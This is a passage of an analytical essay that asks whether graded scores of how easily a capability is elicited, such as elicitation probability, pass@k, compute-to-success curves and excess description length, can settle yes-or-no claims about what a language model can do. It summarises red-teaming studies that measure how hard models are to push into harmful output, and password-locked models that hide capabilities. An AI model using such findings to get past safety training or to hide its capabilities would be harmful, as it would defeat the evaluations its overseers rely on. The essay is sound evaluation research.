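# Whether one graded reachability score can ground yes-or-no claims about what an AI model can do

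## What a capability claim says, and where reachability comes in

Developers, regulators and users of AI make claims about what a model can do, such as that it can pass a bar exam or that it can't help a beginner write malware. People test these claims with capability evaluations. The results are hard to interpret because a language model may fail at a task under one wording of the request and succeed under another, and some capabilities appear only after many attempts or further training. *Eliciting* a capability means getting a model to show it by any of these methods, and evaluators now also score how hard this is. Those scores are graded, while claims about what a model can do are usually yes or no. Using the scores to settle such claims is partly a philosophical problem because it depends on what "can" means.

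In early 2025, Leviathan, Kalman and Matias ran the tests reported in *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2025), giving several language models a list of fifty names and asking for the twenty-fifth. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, answering without step-by-step reasoning, was right 21.33% of the time. When the whole prompt, list and question, was repeated, its accuracy rose to 97.33%. Such a model processes text from left to right and can use only the words before the current one, so with a single copy it goes through all the names before it reaches the question. When it reaches the second copy of the list, it has already processed the question. Padding the single prompt with full stops didn't improve accuracy, so length alone doesn't explain the gain. Repetition mattered much less when models reasoned step by step before answering, making a significant difference in only six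 of 28 comparisons, one of them for the worse.

Someone who asked Flash-Lite only once, as nearly everyone would, had good grounds for saying the model couldn't find the twenty-fifth name on a list, but someone who knew the trick had better grounds for saying the same model could.

### Ability claims

An *ability claim* is a yes-or-no statement of the form "model M can do X". In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin try to say when such a statement is true. They first define M as the function that a language model's parameters and architecture compute. They count everything else as background conditions, including the prompt, the method for picking each next word from the model's probabilities, and the step that splits text into units. Doubling the prompt therefore does not produce a new model. They admit that this definition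 is largely a convention, but it fits how evaluators work, since they vary the prompt and still take themselves to be testing one model.

Philosophers distinguish specific from general abilities, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) explains the difference with a tennis player. Standing at the service line with racquet and ball, she has everything she needs to serve, so she has the *specific* ability to serve. If she is miles from any court without a racquet, she lacks that specific ability but still has the *general* ability, because she has trained to serve and has done it many times. Ability claims about models are mostly claims about general ability, and Harding and Sharadin treat them that way. On that reading, Flash-Lite given a single copy of the prompt looks rather like the player without her racquet.

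The comparison with a tennis player is imperfect in a way that will matter, because testers don't have a list of the prompts a model needs, whereas everybody knows that a tennis player needs a racquet and where to get one.

An account of general ability needs some link between a model's success and an attempt at the task. A simple account, on which M can do X if there are some background conditions under which M reliably does X, lacks this link. Harding and Sharadin think most machine-learning practitioners hold something like this simple account. It gives a plausible answer for the list of names, but it is far too permissive. Suppose a user writes, "Whatever I ask, output 57. What is 23 + 34?" The model correctly answers 57, but no one would take this as evidence that it can add. Requiring reliability doesn't help, because a tester could write the right total into every prompt, whatever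 the two numbers, and a model that only copies would get a perfect score.

### If it tried, it would

The oldest analysis of ability, the *conditional analysis*, goes back at least to Hume. On this analysis, S can do X if and only if S would do X if S tried to do X. It classifies ordinary cases well. Most people count as able to raise an arm, because they would raise it if they tried, and as unable to lift a bus, because they would fail if they tried.

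A fairly mild difficulty arises when a good golfer tries an easy putt and misses. The conditional "if she tries, she succeeds" is false of her on that occasion, yet surely she can make putts like that one. A defender can answer that the miss counts only against her specific ability, and that her general ability depends on how she does over many putts.

Roderick Chisholm and Keith Lehrer made the more damaging objection in the 1960s. Lehrer imagines someone who is offered a bowl of small red sweets and has a pathological aversion to them, perhaps because they look like drops of blood. Her hands work, and if she had chosen to take a sweet, she would have taken one. But the aversion makes her unable to choose to, and so she is, in Lehrer's words, "utterly unable to touch one". The conditional is true even though she lacks the ability. What someone would do if she tried therefore doesn't settle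 what she can do, because she may be unable to try.

### What trying means for a language model

Harding and Sharadin nonetheless build on the conditional analysis. In their version, M can do X if and only if, under some background conditions, this conditional reliably holds across test questions: if M's output is best explained by its being directed at doing X, then M succeeds at X. They use "trying" as shorthand for the first half of the conditional, without committing to the view that models have intentions. An output counts as an attempt when treating it as one best predicts what the model would have produced if the input had been different.

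This gives them a behavioural test. The output is directed at X if it meets two conditions:

- it changes when someone changes the input in a way that matters to X;
- it stays the same when someone changes the input in a way that doesn't matter to X.

If a model that answers 57 to the plain question "What is 23 + 34?" is adding, its answer should change when 23 is replaced with 24, and should stay 57 when the question is rephrased as "What is the sum of 23 and 34?" When the prompt instructs the model to output 57 whatever the question, replacing 23 with 24 leaves the answer at 57, so the first condition fails and the output doesn't count as an attempt at addition. In a companion case from Harding and Sharadin, the prompt asks for a random number between 50 and 60 and the model happens to produce 57. There the second condition fails, since swapping the plus sign for the word "plus" may well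 produce a different number.

An evaluator who follows their protocol runs many questions under several sets of background conditions, discards every output that isn't an attempt, and measures the success rate among the rest. If the rate is high under at least one set of conditions, the evaluator concludes that the model has the ability. By this standard, Flash-Lite can find the twenty-fifth name, assuming its answers under the doubled prompt track changes in the list. It's hard to see how it could get 97% of them right otherwise.

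The test has limits, which they acknowledge. For a task like translation, almost any change to the input matters to the task, which leaves nothing to use for the second condition. Two capabilities that always produce the same behaviour will pass and fail together. Behaviour alone may never settle which explanation of an output is best, so in some cases researchers would have to look at the model's internal computations. Still, the test rules out the copied 57, which the simple account couldn't do.

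### The model that never tries

Problems arise when training changes what a model attempts. Developers commonly tune a model on people's judgements of its answers, and the tuned model then produces hate speech far less often. Harding and Sharadin doubt that this removes the ability, because the tuning changes the model very little compared with its earlier training, a small amount of further training undoes it, and well-chosen prompts get around it. In their terms, the tuned model seldom tries to produce hate speech, but when it does try, it succeeds as before. It seems right to say that the ability has survived but become harder to elicit.

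Then they consider a hypothetical model tuned so well that no prompt gets it to attempt hate speech. They concede that one wants to say this model has lost the ability. Yet, as in the example of the bowl of red sweets, it may still be true that the model would produce hate speech if it tried.

Harding and Sharadin say their notion of trying is so thin that they aren't sure the conditional has a definite truth value for this model. The difficulty remains, because under their protocol the evaluator discards every output from the perfectly tuned model, leaving zero successes out of zero attempts. Reading "if" in the logician's sense, in which a conditional is true whenever its first half is false, would make the model pass automatically. But it would also count a program that emits random words as able to add, because that program never tries to. Harding and Sharadin offer their repair for use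 "if required", and it seems to be required here.

The repair comes from *Agentive Modals* (Mandelkern, Schultheis and Boylan, 2016), which studies "can" as applied to people. On its account, S can do X if and only if there is some action *practically available* to S such that, if S tried to do it, S would do X. Taking a sweet isn't practically available to someone with the phobia, and nothing else she might try would end with a sweet in her hand, so she can't take one. The paper ties availability to what a person could reasonably decide to do, which doesn't carry over to a language model in any obvious way. Harding and Sharadin therefore propose their own measure in a footnote. An action is available to a model, given an input and background conditions, to the extent that the model is likely to perform it. Its availability is the total probability of all the outputs that would count as performing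 it.

Some philosophers object to this kind of repair. Kittle (2023), in *The Conditional Analysis of the Agentive Modals*, presents a dilemma. If the added condition doesn't capture what it is to be able to try, cases like the sweets return, such as that of a man who doesn't know he has the phobia and sees no reason not to take one. If the condition does capture it, it's already an account of being able to do something, and the conditional is unnecessary. Kearl and Wallace, in *Agentive Modals and Agentive Modality*, similarly argue that the best recent conditional accounts take the ability to perform basic actions for granted. They accept this in a theory of what ability sentences mean, but not in an explanation of ability itself.

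For models, the charge of circularity loses most of its force. The probability of a string of words is something one can compute without any prior idea of what the model is able to do. But the other half of Kittle's dilemma still has teeth, as a little arithmetic shows. Leave lucky hits aside. Then, for any one input,

probability of success = probability of an attempt × probability of success given an attempt.

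In an invented example, a model attempts hate speech on 40% of the requests for it before tuning and succeeds in 95% of those attempts, so 38% of requests succeed. After tuning, it makes an attempt on one request in ten thousand, still with 95% success, so 0.0095% of requests succeed. The unrepaired analysis depends only on the success rate per attempt, so it gives the same "yes" for both models, although the tuned one is 4,000 times less likely to comply. The repaired analysis also includes the attempt rate, but the product of the two rates is simply the probability that the model does X. Requiring the model to try still rules out copied and accidental successes, but the rest of the analysis depends mostly on that probability.

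### From a condition to a number

A score can give a yes or a no only once someone sets a cut-off, and Harding and Sharadin don't set one in their footnote. The cut-off has to be above zero, because their imaginary program that emits words at random has some chance of producing any text, including a correct proof or working malware, and they rightly say that hardly any ability claims are true of it. Nothing in the analysis fixes how far above zero the cut-off should be.

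The doubled prompt illustrates a second gap. Availability is defined relative to an input, so a model has no single availability figure for X. Suppose a model almost never does X on ordinary requests but does it nine times in ten after one strange string of characters. X is then highly available given that string, but hardly available given anything people are likely to type. The original analysis requires only that suitable background conditions exist, so one such string would be enough for a "yes" even if no one ever found it. Most people would want to know how hard the string is to find.

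Mandelkern and colleagues describe a similar human case. Lizzie faces a hundred buttons, exactly one of which wins a prize, and she has one press and no idea which button it is. On the most natural reading, they say, it isn't clearly true that she can win. Yet a bystander who knows the answer could truly say that she can win and just has to push the seventh button. Lizzie is physically able to press the winning button in either case, and the verdicts differ because the speakers have different information. The idea that "can" shifts with context is older, and is due above all to David Lewis and Angelika Kratzer. With a language model, it is usually the user who doesn't know which input would work. The number of tries the user gets can also vary. If Lizzie had a hundred presses and no penalty for a wrong button, not knowing which one wins would hardly matter.

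Evaluators therefore need a measure of how hard the search is. A *reachability score* is a number for how easily someone can find an input or procedure that elicits the capability; researchers have several ways of computing one. A *degree cut-off* is the score at which people start to say that the model "can" do the thing. Together, a score and a cut-off give every ability claim a definite answer, and the perfectly tuned model, the strange string and the doubled prompt can all be placed on one scale. The question is whether those answers are right, or whether the right answer can change with who is trying, what resources they have and why anyone is asking, while the score stays the same.

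## Four ways to score how reachable a capability is

Evaluators have four main ways to score how hard a capability is to bring out. They can estimate the probability that a prompt works, count attempts, add up the resources the search uses, or measure what the model needs, either as prompt length or as the amount it must learn from further training. Readers can convert one score into another in one idealised case, but the conversion depends on assumptions that real searches rarely meet. An evaluator therefore usually can't report whichever score is handy and leave readers to convert it.

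### The chance that a prompt works

The software that runs a language model usually picks each next word at random, weighted by probabilities that the model has computed. The same prompt can therefore produce nine refusals and then a full answer. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, define a query's *elicitation probability* as the chance that one output sampled in response to it shows some behaviour B:

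p(x) = Pr(an output sampled in response to query x shows B).

This score has no unit and runs from 0 to 1. An evaluator can estimate it by sampling, say, a hundred outputs and finding the fraction that show B. If B is producing one exact sentence, she can compute the score directly from the model's word probabilities. It is almost the same quantity as Harding and Sharadin's measure of how available an action is to a model.

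Developers test a model on hundreds or thousands of queries, while the public may send the finished product billions a day, so a rare query that works may turn up only after release. Jones and colleagues wanted to forecast the highest elicitation probability in a large set of queries from a much smaller one. They begin by turning each probability into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises. Then they rely on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, to predict how the highest scores behave. If S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ, then for large ψ

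log S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b,

where a and b are constants. They fit this straight line to the ten highest scores in the test set and extend it. To forecast the best query out of 100,000, they find the ψ at which S is 1/100,000 and turn it back into a probability.

They tried this on requests for instructions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using two of Anthropic's Claude models and the versions of both from before their final training. They used 100, 500 or 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast came within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. For misuse forecasts that used 900 queries to predict the result for 90,000, it did so 86% of the time.

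The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. Since 72% of the forecasts were off by at most a factor of ten, the rest must have missed by a factor of at least about 3,000 on average. A simpler method did worse, with an average error of 2.4 powers of ten. Most of these errors were in tiny probabilities, and the average absolute error was below 0.02. But tiny probabilities matter to a developer who wants to know whether anything will go wrong in a billion queries, and the longest extrapolation in the experiments covered three powers of ten.

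The forecast also depends on where the queries come from. Jones and colleagues had another language model write them, and they assume that the test queries and the later ones come from the same distribution. They acknowledge that real adversaries may adapt their queries to the model. The forecast depends on the definition of success too. In most of the misuse tests, B was one specific harmful sentence, which makes the probability easy to compute but leaves out every paraphrase. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, they sampled whole answers, looked for a telling keyword anywhere in them, and correctly forecast 75% of the time whether the best query's probability would exceed one half.

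An evaluator who has a probability for each query still has to combine them into one score. Jones and colleagues mostly use the maximum. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) uses an average instead. Under its definition, a model has a capability if its mean performance, over a distribution of questions and a distribution of prompts, reaches a cut-off τ and is robust to small changes of wording. A single strange string that works nine times in ten would raise the maximum to at least 0.9 but hardly change the average. Each model can also have its own distribution of prompts, so two models can get the same score on quite different prompts.

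*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) uses two cut-offs on the probability of solving a task. Below a tiny value ε, success counts as statistically impossible, and above a higher value δ, the model can solve the task reliably. Between them, neither "can" nor "can't" applies, which seems to describe many real cases correctly. But δ may be any value above 0 and up to 1, so somebody still has to choose it.

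### Counting attempts

People whose prompt fails usually try again. *Pass@k* is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, where k is the elicitor's budget of attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

An evaluator who doesn't know p can work from a sample. Suppose she has made n attempts and c of them succeeded. She can then ask what share of all the possible groups of k attempts from her sample contains at least one success:

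estimated pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. With one success in ten attempts, half of all groups of five include the success, so her estimate of pass@5 is 50%.

This formula describes someone who keeps trying one prompt, or prompts that all work equally often. Jones and colleagues compute a relative of it for someone who sends n different queries once each. The chance that at least one succeeds, which they call the aggregate risk, is

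1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ).

They simulated this for up to 500,000 queries and found that the aggregate risk can be high even when no single query has a high elicitation probability. Their forecasts of the aggregate risk from 1,000 queries were off by an average of 1.3 powers of ten, a factor of about 20.

Using pass@k to score reachability assumes that someone can tell which attempt succeeded. A programmer with ten versions of a function can run her tests on each, but a beginner with ten conflicting laboratory protocols, nine of them wrong, may be unable to tell which to follow. A high pass@10 is then much less useful to him.

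It also ignores how many attempts a success took, as long as it came within the budget. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, imagine asking two models for a defamatory article about a public figure. One complies at once, and the other refuses nine times and complies on the tenth request. With a budget of ten attempts, both score 100%.

### Counting the cost

Ehghaghi and colleagues measure effort by the computation a search uses. Their unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, a single arithmetic step on a computer; a TFLOP is a trillion of these. Running a model takes roughly two FLOPs per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word), so a model with seven billion parameters uses about 4.2 TFLOPs to process 300 tokens. Their total includes the computation used by the target model and by any other model needed to search or to check answers.

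They then let the number of queries λ grow and plot the share of harmful requests that have succeeded, R(λ), against the average computation spent on each request, C̄(λ). This gives a *risk-compute curve*, or risk-pressure curve. To sum up a curve in one number they use

C@τ = the smallest C̄(λ) at which R(λ) ≥ τ,

the computation it takes to reach a success share of τ. They set τ at 50%. If the curve never gets that high, C@τ is infinite.

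The study tested ten models, with up to ten queries for each request, using three search methods that differ widely in how much computation they need. The models included Qwen3-4B, a small model with openly available parameters, and Qwen3-4B-SafeRL, the same model trained further for safety. On a set of 200 harmful requests, the average computation needed for a 50% success rate was as follows:

| Search method | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-4B-SafeRL |
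|---|---|---|
| Cheapest | 21.2 TFLOPs | 24.5 TFLOPs |
| Intermediate | 31.3 TFLOPs | 44.8 TFLOPs |
| Most expensive | never reached | 189.0 TFLOPs |

Safety training made the model harder to misuse with two of the methods but easier with the third, which takes a lot of compute. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest this is because the training used prompts in ordinary language, while the third method finds inputs that look nothing like ordinary language.

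The two models' curves also cross under the intermediate method. The original model resists better when the searcher has little computation, and the safety-trained one resists better when there is more. At τ = 50%, the safety-trained model takes more computation to get past, but at a low enough τ the original would take more. An evaluator's choice of τ when reporting C@τ can therefore change which model looks safer.

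The infinite value in the table should be read as "not reached within ten queries" rather than "never reached". The most resource-intensive method had succeeded on 36% of requests to Qwen3-4B when it used up its ten queries, and the experiment doesn't show what more queries would have done.

The effect of model size also depends on the method. Between the Qwen2.5 models with half a billion and seven billion parameters, the compute needed for a 50% success share rose 20-fold under the most compute-intensive method. It rose only 2.8-fold, from 8.2 to 22.8 TFLOPs, under the least compute-intensive one, which still succeeded within ten queries on 94% of requests to the larger model, compared with 99% for the smaller.

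Computation is an imperfect measure of effort. Ehghaghi and colleagues point out that FLOPs can be converted into energy, hours on a particular chip or dollars, using a factor that depends on the hardware. No such factor converts FLOPs into hours of skilled work, which may be scarcer than computation. Some evaluators count those hours or their cost directly, especially for deployed systems. The effort a user needs also depends on whether they can reuse an earlier search. In one experiment, Ehghaghi and colleagues ran the search on a small model and reused what it found on a larger one, which worked on 15% of requests. Once someone publishes a prompt that works, the next user needs almost no effort to find it, though C@τ for the original search does not change.

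### Length and information

*What's the Magic Word?* (Bhargava, Looi and colleagues, 2023) borrows an idea from control theory, the branch of engineering that studies how to steer a system with input signals. For a starting text x₀, the paper defines the *reachable set* for length k as all the outputs that some prompt of at most k tokens can make the model produce after x₀. A model is *k-ε controllable* on a set of examples if the desired output lies outside the reachable set for at most a share ε of them. The unit is the token, and a low k with a low ε means that short prompts can nearly always produce the desired output.

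They tested three models of the time, two Falcon models and one Llama model, and asked for a single output token after short passages from Wikipedia. With prompts of up to ten tokens, they could make the models produce the actual next token more than 97% of the time. They could produce the 75 tokens a model ranked most likely at least 85% of the time. When they chose the target regardless of its likelihood, they reached it 46% of the time with the smaller Falcon model. In some cases, a prompt of four tokens or fewer made one of the least likely outputs the most likely.

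These percentages are lower bounds, since the searches may have missed prompts that work. Bhargava and colleagues also proved a condition under which no prompt of a given length can produce a given output, but it applies only to a single self-attention layer, which is one component of such a model. Comparing models is also awkward because the Llama models divided text using about 30,000 different tokens and the Falcon models used 65,536, so ten tokens don't amount to the same length of prompt in both.

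Converting tokens into bits partly fixes this. Choosing one of 65,536 tokens takes 16 bits, so a ten-token Falcon prompt can carry 160 bits, and a ten-token Llama prompt about 149. But the conversion also shows a worse problem, which is that the prompt can contain the answer. The experiments asked for one output token, which also takes only 16 bits to specify, so a ten-token prompt can carry ten times the information needed to give the model its answer. Like the instruction to output 57, such a prompt may show that someone can steer the model without showing that the model can do the task.

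A prompt's length is a poor guide to the effort needed to produce it. Repeating everything in a prompt doubles its length, but anyone who has heard of the trick can do it in a second. A string of just ten unusual characters may take a great deal of computation to find.

If a long enough prompt can supply the answer, so can enough training. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, try to tell bringing out a capability from teaching it by measuring how much a model absorbs during fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of a task. Before the model learns from each example, they record how badly it predicted the right answer, as minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to that answer. A confident correct prediction costs close to zero bits and a surprise costs many. They add up these costs over all n examples.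 Then they subtract what n fresh examples would cost the fully trained model:

EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − n × L,

where EDL is the *excess description length*, ℓᵢ is the cost of example i just before the model trains on it, and L is the trained model's average cost on new examples. The result is in bits if the logarithms have base 2, and in nats if they are natural logarithms.

In an invented case, four training examples might take 3, 2, 1 and 1 bits to encode, or 7 in total. If each new example still takes half a bit after training, four of them take 2 bits, and the excess description length is 7 minus 2, or 5 bits. If the answers in the training data are random, a model may memorise them, but it will not get better at predicting new ones, so the excess description length is about zero.

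According to Donoway and colleagues, a model that already has a capability may need only an example or two to show which of several things people want from it. The excess description length per example should then fall steadily as the training set grows, and the total should be small compared with the improvement. A model learning something new must take in many pieces before it can generalise, so the figure per example may rise at first and the total is large. They preview results from a companion experimental paper, in which teaching a model a related skill first cut the information it later needed by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. If those results hold up, they are good evidence that the measure tracks something real.

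Excess description length can't serve as a reachability score alone. It is near zero both when the model already performs the task, so training has nothing to add, and when the answers are random, so there is nothing to learn. To interpret a low value as "easy to bring out", one also has to know how much performance improved. Donoway and colleagues stress that the value also varies with the training algorithm. For example, a higher learning rate can change both the losses during training and the final result.

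Other measures also use further training. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* counts how many of a model's parameters one has to train to elicit a capability. Training just 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the performance gap between the original model and a fully fine-tuned one, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95% of it. Harding and Sharadin suggest using the computation spent on fine-tuning as a proxy, so that a capability counts as more accessible the less computation it takes. That is easy to measure, but a little training can also teach a model something it didn't already know, such as a new telephone number.

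Researchers don't even agree on which kinds of help count as elicitation. *The Master Key Hypothesis* calls a capability latent if someone can bring it out by prompting or by steering the model's internal activity, and absent if it needs explicit training. Donoway and colleagues hold that training can also bring out a latent capability. The same model could therefore lack a capability under the first definition but have it within easy reach under the second.

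### One conversion, and how it fails

Suppose each attempt to get a model to do X succeeds with probability 0.001, independently of the others. The number of attempts that gives an even chance of success follows from the formula for pass@k:

1 − 0.999^k = 0.5, so k = log 0.5 / log 0.999 ≈ 693.

A 95% chance of at least one success takes about 2,995 attempts. If the model has seven billion parameters and each attempt uses 300 tokens, the 693 attempts needed for a 50% chance take about 2,900 TFLOPs. If the success probability is 0.001 because one prompt in a thousand works, picking out that prompt takes about ten bits of information. In this example, probability, attempts, computation and information look like different units for one quantity.

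The result depends almost entirely on the assumption that attempts are independent. When someone sends the same prompt repeatedly, with no memory between attempts, the outputs are independent. But people don't know in advance which prompt has which probability, and they change their prompts when they fail. Suppose one prompt in a thousand always works on a model and the others never do. An elicitor who picks a prompt at random still has a 0.001 chance of success on her first attempt, but how many more attempts she needs depends on how she chooses her next prompts.

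| How she searches | Attempts for a 50% chance |
|---|---|
| Picks a prompt at random every time, forgetting what she has tried | 693 |
| Crosses off each prompt that fails | 500 |
| Learns enough from each failure to rule out half of the remaining prompts | about 10 |
| Picks one prompt at random and keeps repeating it | never |

If a friend has told her the prompt, her first attempt succeeds with probability 1, not 0.001.

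Averaging over elicitors causes a similar problem. Suppose 1% of the people who try know a technique that works one time in ten, and the other 99% have no chance. The average probability per attempt is again 0.001. The conversion predicts that half of them will have succeeded after 693 attempts, but the true figure is about 1%, however long they continue. Those who know the technique need seven attempts for an even chance, and the rest never succeed, so 693 is wrong for both groups. When people's chances differ but each person's chance stays the same across attempts, using the average overstates how many will succeed within any given number of attempts greater than one. It also hides the few who succeed almost immediately.

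Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) built models with this property on purpose. In *The Elicitation Game*, they trained language models to hide capabilities that a password reveals, to test how well various methods bring them out. Someone who has the password can use the capability straight away, while an evaluator without it has to search or train. The parameters are the same in both cases, so a score that depended only on the model would be the same for both people.

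The *success function*, the probability that an elicitor from a given population, with a given budget, gets the model to do X, would determine how long the search takes. Pass@k is its value for a budget of k attempts, and C@τ is the amount of computation at which it reaches τ. The elicitation probability is its value for a single attempt with a particular query, and averaging over queries requires a distribution of prompts. Prompt length and excess description length relate to it less directly, but computing prompt length still requires a length limit and a search method, and computing excess description length requires a training algorithm and a set of examples. Anyone who reports one of these scores has therefore made assumptions about who is searching, how, or with what budget, even if the ability claim that follows mentions only the model.

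## The case for one scale with a movable cut-off

A supporter of a single scale can admit that every reachability score depends on assumptions about who is searching and how. They can argue that once those assumptions are fixed, the score is something like a height. It measures how much of a capability is within reach, and the people using the word "can" decide how much is enough.

Jaster (2020), in *Agents' Abilities*, develops the comparison with height. A boy may be tall compared with the other children at his kindergarten but not tall when he is reaching for a windowsill. Two people who say these things don't contradict each other, because they agree about his height and apply different cut-offs. Jaster thinks "can" works in much the same way. A woman who has driven once or twice, badly, may truly say she can drive when the task is to move a car across an empty car park, and truly say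 she can't when the task is to cross a crowded city, even though her driving hasn't changed.

If "can" depends on a movable cut-off on a single scale, two evaluators might accept the same score and still disagree about whether a model can write malware. They would disagree only about the cut-off, and could settle the matter by stating the cut-offs they have in mind.

### Three versions of the scale

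The idea of a scale came from work on *dispositions*, which are tendencies that a thing has even when it isn't showing them. Fragility is the stock example. On a simple analysis, much like the conditional analysis of ability, a glass is fragile if and only if it would break if dropped. Manley and Wasserman's *On linking dispositions and conditionals* (2008) rejects analyses of this kind. One of its examples, which Vetter discusses in *On Linking Dispositions and Which Conditionals?*, is a sturdy concrete block that survives heavy blows but has one weak spot. If it is dropped on a particular corner, at just the right angle and with just the right force, a chain reaction breaks it. We wouldn't call the block fragile because of this, and we wouldn't stop calling a crystal glass fragile because it survived one odd kind of drop.

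They therefore replaced the single conditional with a proportion:

N is disposed to do M in condition C if and only if N would do M in a suitable share of the C-cases.

A C-case is one specific way the condition can come about, such as a drop from a certain height onto a certain surface. The glass breaks in most C-cases, and the block breaks in very few. The block closely resembles the model that almost never does X except after one strange string of characters.

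Vetter noticed that chance causes trouble for this definition. Suppose a plate has a 1% chance of surviving any given drop. If a C-case counts only when the plate breaks in every possible situation that fits its description, then no C-case counts and the plate isn't fragile, which is absurd. Vetter therefore counts single, fully specified situations instead of kinds of drop. The plate breaks in 99% of them, so it's fragile. One could instead use two cut-offs, one for how likely the plate must be to break in a given kind of drop, and another for how many kinds of drop must make it that likely. Vetter prefers a single cut-off because it is simpler, and asks anyone who wants two to show what the extra complexity explains.

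For language models, counting single situations amounts to averaging the elicitation probability over prompts. The average is 1% if every prompt works one time in a hundred, and also 1% if one prompt in a hundred always works and the rest never do. Two cut-offs can distinguish these cases, while a single average can't. The difference matters to anyone who keeps repeating one prompt.

Vetter's book *Potentiality* (2015) adds an account of what the scale measures. As Iwata summarises it in *Reading Seminar Handout*, a champagne glass and a diamond both have the *potentiality* to break, the glass to a much higher degree, while a quantity of water doesn't have it at all. People call something fragile when it has this potentiality to a sufficient degree, which means, roughly, that it breaks in enough of the possible situations where its internal make-up is the same. Only the cut-off, not the degree,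 varies with the conversation. One difficulty Iwata records is that a context-independent quantity is harder to find for fragility than for tallness, where we can use a height such as 170 cm.

Jaster applies the idea of a proportion to abilities. On her *success view*,

S is able to do X if and only if S does X in a large enough proportion of the relevant possible situations in which S intends to do X.

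A darts player can hit the bull's-eye if she hits it in a large enough proportion of the relevant situations in which she intends to. This proportion is her *modal success rate*. Her track record is only evidence of that rate, since a bad player may have had a lucky evening. Similarly, an evaluator's test results are only evidence of what a model would do on prompts nobody has sent.

The success view has a broader form that avoids the awkwardness of saying what a model "intends". Jaster replaces the intention with any trigger to which doing X would be a successful response, given some aim that matters in the conversation. The aim needn't be the speaker's own. In her example, a tyrant planning a chemical attack complains that the plants in the area have the ability to absorb his poison. Absorbing it serves the aims of the people who live there, not his. For a model, the trigger can be a request.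 Working malware is then a successful response given the aim of the person who asked for it, even if the developer wanted the model to refuse.

The success view also implies that the perfectly tuned model, which never attempts hate speech, lacks the ability to produce it. Jaster discusses a coma patient who would raise her arm if she intended to, but who can't form the intention. As long as the coma is held fixed, there are no relevant situations in which she intends to raise it. Her success rate is therefore zero divided by zero, which has no value, so it can't be high enough for her to have the ability. If the trigger is an attempt, the model lacks the ability for the same reason. If the trigger is a request, the model's success rate is zero, which is too low.

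### What the scale explains

People often compare abilities. A meteorologist who is right nine times in ten is better at forecasting than one who is right half the time. Vetter points out in *Are Abilities Dispositions?* that we say one person is "better able" to play the piano than another, whereas we say only that one glass is more fragile than another. A proportion of successes comes in degrees, so it can account for these comparisons. A single conditional can't, because it is either true or false. Nor can the view that "can" means bare possibility, because on that view one possible success is as good as a thousand.

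The scale also explains borderline cases. If someone gets across the city without hitting anyone but stalls at every junction, there may be no answer to whether she can drive. On the scale view, her ability has a definite degree, but the cut-off in the conversation isn't precise enough to settle which side of it she is on. The same goes for models that solve a task more often than chance but too rarely for anyone to rely on them.

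The cut-off also depends on the stakes. A programmer who reads every line before running it may say that a model can write database queries if it gets 60% of them right, while a hospital that runs the queries unchecked may say that a model can't, even if it gets 99% right. They can agree on a model's success rate, but the hospital requires a higher one. When success is itself the harm, as with malware, caution lowers the cut-off, because even a small chance of success may be too much.

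The hospital example is weaker evidence than it looks, because high stakes can also make people want to be surer of the facts before they act. A hospital might use the same degree cut-off as the programmer but a higher *confidence cut-off*, the probability it requires that the model has reached that score. Someone who says "I wouldn't say it can" after a small trial may mean either that 60% isn't enough or that twenty test queries don't establish 60%. Only cases in which everyone is certain of the score show that the degree cut-off has moved. The car park case comes close, since the woman knows well enough how she drives.

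The scale view also makes a prediction that could turn out to be false. Iwata's summary of Vetter includes the principle that if x is disposed to do F, and y is more disposed to do it than x, then y is disposed to do it too. Moving the cut-off changes how many things pass, but never their order. So if "can" is true of one model and false of another in one conversation, no other conversation should reverse both verdicts. If one does, a movable cut-off doesn't fully explain when "can" is true.

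### Context does more than move the cut-off

Jaster's account only partly supports the single scale, because context sets both how high the proportion of successes must be and which situations count in calculating it. Suppose Fred has trained to do handstands and has just broken his arm. If the relevant situations are all those in which he has his usual muscles and sense of balance, he succeeds in most of them and can do a handstand. If they include only situations in which his arm is broken, he can't. The cut-off may be the same in both cases while the success rate differs, much as two boys of different heights can be judged by the same standard for "tall".

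Context also decides how much the quality of a performance matters. Jaster offers what she calls a toy model, in which

SR = m × R + n × A.

SR is the overall success rate, R is the proportion of relevant situations in which the agent does X at all, and A is the average quality of what she does, where 1 is an ideal performance and 0 is a failure. The weights m and n depend on what people in the conversation care about.

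Which of two models ranks higher can depend on the weights given to reliability (R) and quality (A). Take two invented coding models. The first produces a working program on 90% of requests, with an average quality of 0.5 when it works, so its R is 0.9 and its A is 0.45. The second produces one on only 60% of requests, but with an average quality of 0.9, so its R is 0.6 and its A is 0.54. The first model ranks higher unless A gets more than about 3.3 times the weight of R. Jaster grants in a footnote that context can determine the ordering on the scale as well as the cut-off.

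A defender of one scale can reply that writing programs that work and writing good programs are two abilities with similar names, each with its own scale. That is fair, and developers could report both. But every such reply adds qualifications to the ability claim. "The model can write programs" no longer identifies a scale unless someone specifies the kind of program and the situations.

### Counting the uncountable

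Even when the relevant situations are settled, it isn't obvious that one can take a proportion of them. Jaster raises this difficulty against her own view, using the example of all the possible situations in which she intends to jump. There are infinitely many of these, because the length of each hair on her head can vary continuously. She jumps in infinitely many of them too, and dividing one infinite number by another gives no useful success rate.

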